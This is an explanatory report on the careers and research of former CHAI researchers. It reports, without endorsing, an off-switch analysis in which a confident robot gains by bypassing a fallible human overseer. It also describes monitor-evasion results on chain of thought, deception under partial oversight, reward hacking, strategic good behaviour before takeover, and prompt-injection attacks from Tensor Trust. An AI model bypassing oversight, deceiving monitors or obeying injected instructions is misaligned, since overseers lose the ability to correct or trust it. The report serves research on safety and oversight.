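# Where researchers from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI went after 2020

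## What is CHAI, and where did its people go after 2020?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what their users or designers intend. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has led it since the university launched it in August 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it made the grant because an academic centre would help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it.

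By the spring of 2022, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students, a staff of five, and branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). Most of the students and staff who have left since 2020 now work at frontier labs (companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models), at safety nonprofits, or as professors.

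### The aim and the assistance game

In a set of conference slides, Russell (2017) wrote that the centre should "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems", and nearly the same wording appears in the progress reports of 2022 and 2023. He wants researchers to abandon the "standard model" of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. His example is the social media feed, where algorithms that maximise engagement choose much of what people read and, in his view, have pushed users towards extremes.

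In Russell's replacement, the machine's only objective is to help people get the future they prefer. It starts out uncertain what that future is, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about it. "Provably" is a high standard. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) wrote that designers should be able to prove that a system will work in unexpected situations as well as expected ones, and that it is not enough for the system to seem to work. Large language models fall well short of this standard because nobody knows the principles on which a trained network performs its task.

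The mathematical form of the idea is the assistance game, a model of a human and a machine that share a goal, which only the human knows at the start. The machine has to work out the goal from what the human does, so reward learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback, happens while the machine acts. The first version, from 2016, was called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

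In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game to show why a machine's uncertainty is useful. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the key assumption, that the human knows what the action is worth to them and the robot does not.

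Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options have these average values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. A more confident robot gains less from deferring, but it still gains. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.9, acting at once yields 7 and deferring yields 9.

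Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general case. If U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, the robot's incentive to defer is Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0), the average value of deferring minus that of the better alternative. If the human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

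The proof leans on a human who chooses well. Let the human choose wrongly a fraction e of the time. In the first example deferring is now worth 6 − 14e, so once errors pass about 43% the robot does better to switch itself off. In the second it is worth 9 − 11e, and there the robot does better to bypass the human once errors pass about 18%. A confident robot with a fallible overseer thus has a reason to ignore the switch, and sometimes that is the right answer: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red button. (Their own model of error is subtler than a fixed rate, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise.)

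### Who left, and for where

CHAI's online directory, *Our People*, listed 22 alumni in September 2026. These are former students, postdocs, research engineers and staff; the directory lists interns and faculty separately. The table includes 21 of the 22, leaving out Dorsa Sadigh because she finished at CHAI in 2017. It also includes six people, marked with an asterisk, who are not in the directory's alumni section but whose departures appear in other records. A dash in the third column means that only the later job is on record.

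| Name | Role and years at CHAI | First job after CHAI | Latest job on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | PhD student, 2014–2020 | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis | PhD student, 2016–2023 | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Alex Turner | Research fellow, 2022–2023 | — | Google DeepMind |
| Scott Emmons* | PhD student, undated | — | Google DeepMind |
| Erik Jenner* | PhD student, from 2022 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
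| Niklas Lauffer* | PhD student, 2021–2026 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Olivia Watkins | PhD student, 2019–2024 | — | OpenAI |
| Sam Toyer | PhD student, 2018–2024 | — | OpenAI |
| Hanlin Zhu* | PhD student, 2021–2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Smitha Milli | PhD student, 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Meta |
| Cody Wild | Research engineer, 2018–2021 | Google Research | Google |
| Adam Gleave | PhD student, 2017–2023 | FAR AI | FAR AI |
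| Vael Gates | PhD student, 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | FAR AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | PhD student, 2018–2022 | — | Center for AI Safety |
| Lawrence Chan | PhD student, to 2023 | — | METR |
| Daniel Filan | PhD student, undated | — | MATS |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD student, 2013–2020 | Professor, MIT | Professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | PhD student, 2013–2018 | Waymo | Professor, Princeton |
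| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Professor, Oregon State | Professor, Oregon State |
| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Professor, University of Southern California | Professor, University of Southern California |
| Andrea Bajcsy* | PhD student, undated | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Caroline Jeanmaire | Director of strategic research, 2019–2021 | — | PhD student, Oxford |
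| George Matheos | Undergraduate, undated | — | PhD student, MIT |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | PhD student, 2015–2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Hortus AI |
| Thanard Kurutach | PhD student, 2016–2020 | Cruise | Cruise |
| Steven Wang | Research engineer, 2018–2021 | Master's student, ETH Zurich | None listed since |
| Noor Brody* | Operations assistant, undated | SimpleLab | SimpleLab |

CHAI lists 21 alumni. Seven are at frontier labs: three at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Meta and one in another part of Google. Five work at safety nonprofits, four are professors and two are doctoral students. The other three are Gilbert, who runs a company; Kurutach, who is at the self-driving car firm Cruise; and Wang, whose entry lists nothing after his master's degree.

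Including the asterisked names brings the total to 27 people. Eleven went to frontier labs, five to nonprofits (unchanged), and four elsewhere, while the universities have five professors and two doctoral students. The labs' share rises from a third to about two fifths because most of the people missing from the alumni section went to labs.

They are missing for clerical reasons. CHAI lists Emmons as an affiliate, a group otherwise made up mostly of outside professors. It still lists Jenner, Lauffer and Zhu as current students, although Jenner has been at Google DeepMind since February 2025, according to *Erik Jenner*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. He joined two and a half years after CHAI (2022) welcomed him as a new doctoral student. Bajcsy and Brody are not in the directory. Russell listed Paria Rashidinejad among the 2022–23 graduates, with a postdoc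 at the Berkeley AI Research Lab, but CHAI still lists her as a research fellow, so the table leaves her out.

More of these entries are probably out of date. The student list still includes Rachel Freedman, who began her doctorate in 2019, Micah Carroll and Cassidy Laidlaw, who began in 2020, and Johannes Treutlein, who began in 2022. Gleave, Toyer and Watkins took five or six years, so at least Freedman, Carroll and Laidlaw could well have left by now. Three more departures would be enough to shift the shares again. Kurutach's entry lists the same employer as CHAI's 2021 announcement and may not have been updated since.

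Some researchers only partly left CHAI. Andrew Critch, a research scientist, worked there full-time from 2017 to 2021. Since spring 2022 he has run a company, Encultured AI, and spent about one day a week at Berkeley, according to his Foresight Institute profile. The directory still lists him as a current researcher.

### First jobs, year by year

A directory of current jobs also doesn't show how people reached them. Gates and Gilbert both went from CHAI to university postdocs, and Milli held one too, but none of the three is at a university now. Fisac went from Waymo, the self-driving car company, to a professorship. CHAI's announcements from the time are better evidence of people's first jobs after CHAI.

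In 2020 CHAI announced professorships for Fisac at Princeton and Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and a job for Shah at DeepMind. Fisac's start date is uncertain, since CHAI's announcement gives summer 2020 and Russell gives July 2021. The following May, CHAI (2021) reported postdocs for Gates at Stanford and Gilbert at Cornell Tech. A second notice that year added Mohan's professorship, Wang's master's course, Kurutach's job at Cruise and Wild's at Google Research. Of the six people newly listed in 2021, four stayed in universities and none joined a safety nonprofit.

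The graduates of 2022–23 spread out more. Of the four Russell named, Gleave went to FAR AI, the nonprofit he founded, Dennis joined DeepMind, Rashidinejad took a postdoc, and Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. In June 2026, the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), the larger lab that includes CHAI, published its list of graduating students. Russell had advised two of them, Zhu, who was going to OpenAI, and Lauffer, who was going to Google DeepMind (BAIR 2026).

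Fisac had already worked at Waymo, so Princeton was not his first job after CHAI. Excluding him, universities hired one of the two people in the 2020 announcement, four of six in 2021, two of four in 2022–23 and neither of the two in 2026. With numbers this small, one person's decision can greatly change a year's share. The announcements also have gaps. For example, Hendrycks and Milli both finished in 2022, but neither is among the four people Russell named. The table partly fills the gap between 2023 and 2026 with Watkins, Toyer and Jenner, who are all at frontier labs. That makes five people with a recorded departure in 2024 or later, all of whom are at Google DeepMind or OpenAI or on their way there. The pattern is striking, but it would miss any new professor or nonprofit employee whose entry nobody had updated.

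### The professors

Three of the five who became professors had worked on interaction between people and machines, mostly robots. Hadfield-Menell was first author on the off-switch paper, and in his doctoral research he looked for ways to build uncertainty about the objective into a machine. Fisac studied collision avoidance and systems of several robots. He also reworked the assistance game with Gates and Hadfield-Menell. Their solution treats the human as a teacher, whose behaviour is meant to be instructive, and the robot as a pupil that takes this into account. The results suggested that such robots make more competent partners. Earlier solutions had assumed that the human and the robot were both perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Bıyık works on robots that actively seek out human feedback. Mohan's field is causal inference, and AI safety is one of her several interests.

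Professors train students, and some of those students have come to Berkeley. Julian Yocum earned his degrees at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him, and started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. Bıyık was Sadigh's doctoral student at Stanford before his CHAI postdoc. These are only two cases, but professors keep training doctoral students for decades, and researchers at companies ordinarily train none.

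### The former interns

The directory has about 60 former interns, nearly three times as many as it has alumni. The counts above exclude them because they would dominate the totals and could not be counted reliably, since most of their entries are biographies from the time of the internship. Neel Nanda is listed as a recent Cambridge mathematics graduate who worked with Filan on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. David Lindner is listed as a master's student at ETH Zurich, working with Shah on how to infer people's preferences from the state they have left the world in. Joe Benton was about to begin a doctorate at Oxford and was looking for ways to have a learning system ask for more information when it needs it. Two entries name an employer but give no date. Beth Barnes, from the first cohort in 2017, is listed at OpenAI, and Matthew Rahtz, an intern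 in 2018, at DeepMind.

Several interns later took other positions at CHAI. Jenner, Treutlein and Yocum became doctoral students there, and Turner returned as a research fellow in 2022.

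## What did those who joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta work on?

Seven former CHAI researchers at these companies have published enough to compare their work before and after the move. Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Scott Emmons work on alignment at Google DeepMind. Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins study misuse and manipulation of models at OpenAI. Michael Dennis builds simulated worlds at Google DeepMind, outside its safety team, and Smitha Milli studies human preferences at Meta. Most of them still study a question they worked on at Berkeley, but they use different methods, and almost none of their work now involves the assistance game.

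### Shah's dissertation: what a room reveals about its owner

Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. His first project there was on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals by watching them act. At the time, he thought a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, so researchers had to give it the right one. By December 2020 he had changed his mind. "I just wouldn't agree with this now", he said on AXRP (2020), a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, another CHAI student.

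In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (2020), Shah looks for evidence about preferences that people provide without any effort. He argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn what they want by looking around.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the main example for a general audience. Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door will break the vase. But Alice was in the room long before the robot. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The intact vase suggests that she has been walking around it.

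Some invented numbers show how strong the inference is. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice wants the vase whole, doesn't care, or wants it broken. Suppose also that the vase would have survived until today with probability 0.99 if she wants it whole, 0.30 if she doesn't care, and 0.01 if she wants it broken. If the robot finds the vase whole, it should believe with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30 + 0.01), or about 76%, that she wants it whole. If the vase were in a corner that Alice rarely visits, it might survive with probability 0.95 even if she didn't care. The 76% would then drop to about 51%, and the robot would learn little except that she doesn't want the vase broken. The inference is similarly weak in one of Shah and Krasheninnikov's test rooms.

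Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works with reward functions instead of three hypotheses. It assumes that Alice acted for a fixed number of steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually, but not always, chose good actions. It then looks for the reward θ that makes the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀.

The calculation is feasible in a small grid world whose rules the robot knows, but larger worlds have far too many possible pasts. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, sampled likely pasts instead. One neural network predicts which action led to the present state, a second predicts the state before that action, and the method repeats these two steps to work backwards in time. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned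 to balance the cheetah in roughly the same way. An earlier method had needed 750 human comparisons to teach the cheetah to run. However, the snapshot included the speed of each joint, and Lindner and Shah judged the balancing by watching videos, in which the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground.

Even if the robot's inference were perfect, it would have what Shah calls a "status quo bias". If Alice's room is messy, the reward that best explains the room's state gives no credit for tidying it. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, with a weight to balance them. In the dissertation, Shah turned to the assistance game, in which the robot uses the room to form its first beliefs about what Alice wants, then revises them as the two interact.

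### Shah at DeepMind

Two years after Shah joined DeepMind's technical safety team, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described a problem that better reward learning cannot solve by itself. A system can receive correct rewards throughout training and still learn the wrong goal, because two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training may lead to different behaviour afterwards.

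In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it learns to follow an expert bot that knows the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. An incompetent agent would have done better, since the agent got stuck near the edge of the map when the researchers flipped its view upside down, and standing still usually earns a reward of 0 or 1.

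They also found the problem in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example arithmetic dialogues that each required asking for two unknown values before answering. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

More varied training can help. In a game with apples, shields and monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields after all the monsters were dead, because they had rarely seen a world without monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen one, and went back to collecting apples. To use this remedy, designers have to know which situations are missing from the training data. The experiments don't show whether these systems represent goals internally, since Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour.

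It is not clear exactly when Shah began leading the team. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) described him as a member in June 2023. He was head of AGI Safety and Alignment by December 4, 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him again. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) He reports to Anca Dragan, a CHAI faculty member who co-supervised his doctorate with Russell.

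*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out the team's overall plan in April 2025. Thirty people wrote it, including three CHAI alumni (Shah, Turner and Emmons), two former interns (David Lindner and Neel Nanda) and Dragan. The plan differs greatly from Russell's hope for provably beneficial machines. Shah and colleagues accept that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, since they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They mostly want methods that a company can quickly add to its existing training methods.

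They concentrate on misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, where the model knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. They propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well. People will struggle to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, so two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Developers would also search for unusual inputs that make the model behave badly and train it on those.

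The second line of defence is designed for the case where training has failed. The company treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one that uses more. The simplest argument that the models of early 2025 were safe was that they were not capable of severe harm, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working. They present the whole plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems.

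Google DeepMind's plan has one sentence on CHAI's central idea in its discussion of corrigibility, which means a system's willingness to let people correct it. An agent that is unsure of its goal and learns it from human behaviour might have some of the benefits of corrigibility. A simpler alternative in the same passage is to train the model to keep people informed and in control, which needs no new algorithm. Uncertainty has a larger role in the plans for monitoring, where it is a reason to defer, as in the off-switch game. A monitor that doesn't know whether an action is safe should reject it or flag it for review, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained when it announced the plan.

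Shah's case for ordinary engineering methods rests on his view that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default outcome. In the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said developers could easily train models to deceive them by accident. But he expects companies to train models on tasks that last at most a week or a month. A model that learned to cheat on those tasks would most likely have the goal of getting a high score by the end of the task, whereas taking over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He concedes that short-term deception might generalise into long-term deception.

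He also expects researchers to see many of the problems early enough to work on them. This is the most doubtful step, because a model could behave well as a strategy until it was strong enough to take over. Shah acknowledges this, and the good behaviour of current models doesn't reassure him much, since people can still follow what those models are doing. He says in the transcript posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that the team usually plans for problems three months to five years ahead.

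By the summer of 2026 the team's work had moved closer to Google's products. The team used to avoid the everyday alignment problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) now think current models are probably similar enough to those that will speed up AI research for this work to carry over. They also want to be ready in case a near-future Gemini model does that research itself.

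Their main bet is on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers had dismissed this reasoning as evidence because it often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that the mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Hard tasks require it to, so monitoring the text should provide some evidence of how it reached its answer. Their own impression is that the team helped change the field's view. They are also preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read.

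The interpretability group had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, it moved most of its effort elsewhere. Research on debate between models continues, but most of the recent experiments are unpublished. Neither assistance games nor learning preferences from the state of the world appears in the summary.

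### Emmons and Turner

Emmons has studied the limits of what an overseer can see, first at CHAI and then at DeepMind. With Lang, Foote and colleagues, he showed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that when human raters see only part of what a system did, training on their ratings can reward the system for making its work look better than it is. At DeepMind he led the main experimental test of the team's argument about chain of thought, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor while reasoning through a hard task, but only with substantial help. The result supports monitoring for the models he tested, though more capable ones may need less help.

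Turner changed research topics before he joined DeepMind. His doctoral work at Oregon State was largely mathematical and included a proof that, in many environments, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. By 2023 he was working on steering vectors. To make one, a researcher records a network's internal activity on two contrasting pieces of text and takes the difference. Adding that difference back in while the model writes shifts the tone or topic without any retraining. Shah and colleagues call this a notable technique for controlling a model from the inside. As a research scientist at DeepMind, Turner has also argued that writing about dangerous AI may be self-fulfilling, because models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. The 2025 plan treats this as a serious possibility and cites an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking, or exploiting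 flaws in a scoring system, made a model do more of it. The obvious remedy is to filter such writing out of the training data, but a model that has never read about alignment may be less useful for alignment research. Shah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had wanted to add alignment papers to the data a few years earlier, but that many would now remove them.

### Toyer and Watkins

Toyer and Watkins worked together at CHAI on prompt injection, in which someone takes control of a model by hiding instructions in the text it reads. For *Tensor Trust* (2023), they and their colleagues built an online game in which players protected an account with written instructions and tried to get past other players' protections. Players produced more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, and many of the models the team tested were vulnerable.

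Toyer, now a researcher at OpenAI, still works on the subject. He co-wrote *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models are harder to manipulate when given more time to reason. They usually were, and for many kinds of attack the success rate fell towards zero. Exceptions included cases where the rules were ambiguous and more reasoning did not settle what the model should do.

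Watkins had earlier studied how people can teach machines with advice instead of rewards. At OpenAI she has worked on the risks of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, since anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model, before its release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, although the experiment was a stricter test than evaluating the unmodified model would have been.

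### Dennis: from regret to world models

Dennis's best-known work at CHAI is about where training environments come from. A designer who wants an agent to cope with unfamiliar mazes could generate them at random, but most will teach it little. A program that builds the mazes where the agent scores worst will soon wall off the exit. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had the program maximise regret instead, meaning the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Invented scores for three mazes show the difference:

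| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program rewarded for low scores picks the impossible maze, while one that maximises regret picks the hard maze, from which the agent has most to learn, and must find new weaknesses as the agent improves. Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which nobody knows in advance, so the method trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the gap between their scores as an estimate. If the program and both agents reach equilibrium, the first agent's worst-case regret is as low as it can be. Training isn't guaranteed to reach that point, but the trained agents solved unfamiliar mazes that agents from the two simpler methods failed to solve.

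Russell and Andrew Critch were among the co-authors. The work is useful for safety because an agent that prepares for the worlds where it could most improve is less likely to be overconfident in a new one. Shah and colleagues list it in the 2025 plan among ways of limiting how hard a system optimises, but warn that the purest versions would greatly reduce performance.

Dennis went to DeepMind's open-endedness team, which works on systems that keep producing new things to learn. He is the second author of *Genie* (Bruce et al., 2024), which describes a model with 11 billion parameters that generates playable worlds. The model learned from internet videos, mainly of two-dimensional platform games. The videos came with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to infer a small set of actions that would explain the change from one frame to the next. A user can give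 the model a picture and then move around inside the scene. DeepMind credited Dennis as a contributor to Genie 2, the three-dimensional successor it announced in December 2024.

This work is closely linked to Dennis's doctorate, since an agent that learns from an endless supply of environments needs something to produce them. But its purpose is to make agents more capable and general, so it would be a mistake to count him as an alignment researcher because he trained at CHAI and works at Google DeepMind.

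### Milli: what people click and what they want

The title of Milli's 2022 dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, could also describe all her work since. A company that ranks posts by clicks and replies treats one signal, engagement, as the whole of what people want. Milli, Belli and Hardt had used Twitter data to look for better measures in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), giving special weight to the rare occasions when users asked to see less of something.

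After her doctorate, Milli led an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected the top ten tweets from each user's personalised feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They then asked the users about these tweets. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

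The audit supports part of Russell's complaint about social media, that maximising engagement does not give people what they want. It can't show that the feed makes anyone more extreme over time, because it measured reactions to one set of tweets and did not follow people for months. When the researchers instead ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen less from the other side.

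After auditing one social media company, Milli joined another, Meta, her latest employer on record. There she has studied the same question in chatbots. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses.

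This causes trouble for the usual way of collecting preferences, in which people choose the best of several answers to the same question. If the answers all reflect similar values, people with different values can't express them, however many people a company asks. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead prompted a model to write answers that differed from one another, and found that training methods then learned the differences between people's preferences much better. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the five countries. It records disagreements that earlier datasets would have missed, but a developer who trains one model for everybody still has to decide whose preferences to prioritize.

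## What did those who chose safety nonprofits do, and why?

CHAI lists five alumni at safety nonprofits. Lawrence Chan, whom it lists at METR, has written the most openly of the five about his choices, including one he came to regret. He says he has since left METR for a California state office that collects reports of AI accidents.

### Chan at Berkeley and Redwood

Chan studied computer science, logic and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on forecasting with machine learning. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell supervised his doctorate at Berkeley. According to MATS's *Lawrence Chan*, he did conceptual work on learning human values before moving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to study adversarial training and interpretability. His break with CHAI was gradual, and in May 2023, when Chan was already in his second job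 outside the university, Russell still counted his papers among those of CHAI's graduate students.

Adversarial training, which is also part of Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, means training a system on inputs that make it fail. Chan co-wrote the paper on Redwood's 2022 experiment, an early test of how well the method works. One language model continued passages of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that described an injury. Because the injuries stood in for catastrophes, Redwood wanted a filter that never failed, which is much harder to achieve than one that seldom fails.

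Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. A software tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's output and suggested replacements. After Redwood retrained the classifier on the examples they found, the time contractors needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary text. A strict threshold had already cut the share of injurious continuations there from about 2.4% to 0.003%, though at that rate about 30 in every million would still be injurious. The retraining did double the time an attacker needs, which is real progress but offers little protection against an attacker who has a week. Redwood later conceded that it had fallen well short of its aim.

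Chan thought that much of his usefulness in these years came from getting other people's projects finished and written up as proper papers. One of them was a study, with the former CHAI intern Neel Nanda, of how a small network learns modular arithmetic.

### Leaving METR and coming back

In January 2023 Chan joined ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team became the independent nonprofit METR later that year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had been one of CHAI's first interns in 2017. Chan worked there on safety standards for AI companies, and in September 2023 he wrote that he was reasonably sure this was one of the most useful things he could be doing.

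He wrote this at the top of a list of nine projects he would consider if he were not at ARC Evals. His most likely alternative was technical research, and the first direction he named was what he called ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand most of what a network does by working up from its smallest components. He also considered grantmaking and running a fund for independent researchers. Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah and Rachel Freedman, all from CHAI, were among those who commented on the draft.

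Several of the other ideas were meant to address a shortage of supervisors. He thought the field had done very well at attracting students but badly at finding senior people to mentor them and lead teams. Going back to his doctorate might have been his best way to recruit professors.

Chan had no objection in principle to working at a frontier lab. He thought there was a decent chance he would work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind if he returned to technical research. The drawback he mentioned was that the priorities of managers and teams would affect which projects he could do.

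About six weeks after publishing the list, he left and started work on its first item. One project used an understanding of how a small network works to shorten a mathematical proof about its accuracy, so that the proof's length measured how good the understanding was. Another examined how networks compute with more features than they have neurons. He also organised an interpretability workshop at a large machine learning conference in 2024. The room was so full that fire rules kept people out, but he was unsure how much the workshop had done for AI safety.

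Chan rejoined METR in August 2024. He called his earlier departure a mistake "ex post", though sensible given what he knew at the time. His ideas about interpretability had been weaker than he believed, and he had undervalued both METR's resources and how much he could do there. He would now advise his 2023 self to stay and make better use of the position. He would also replace one item on the list, recruiting senior academics, with policy work through governments' AI safety institutes.

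This is one person's hindsight, and Chan had by then gone back to the employer he was praising. He regrets working alone or in loose collaborations rather than in an organisation with staff and a programme. It is still informative that he doesn't say he should have joined a company or stayed at Berkeley.

### METR's time horizon

METR tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which Barnes and Chan wrote with others. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

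METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

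Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon, and k a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and k = 1:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model has an 80% time horizon of only 30 minutes. Anyone who needs reliable work should look at the shorter figure.

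The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an AI doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

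METR's time-horizon figures rose fast in 2026. In January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 50 minutes, as its example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from about 14.5 before METR corrected an error. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

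*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Barnes was a contributor. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year.

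The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than they should be, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

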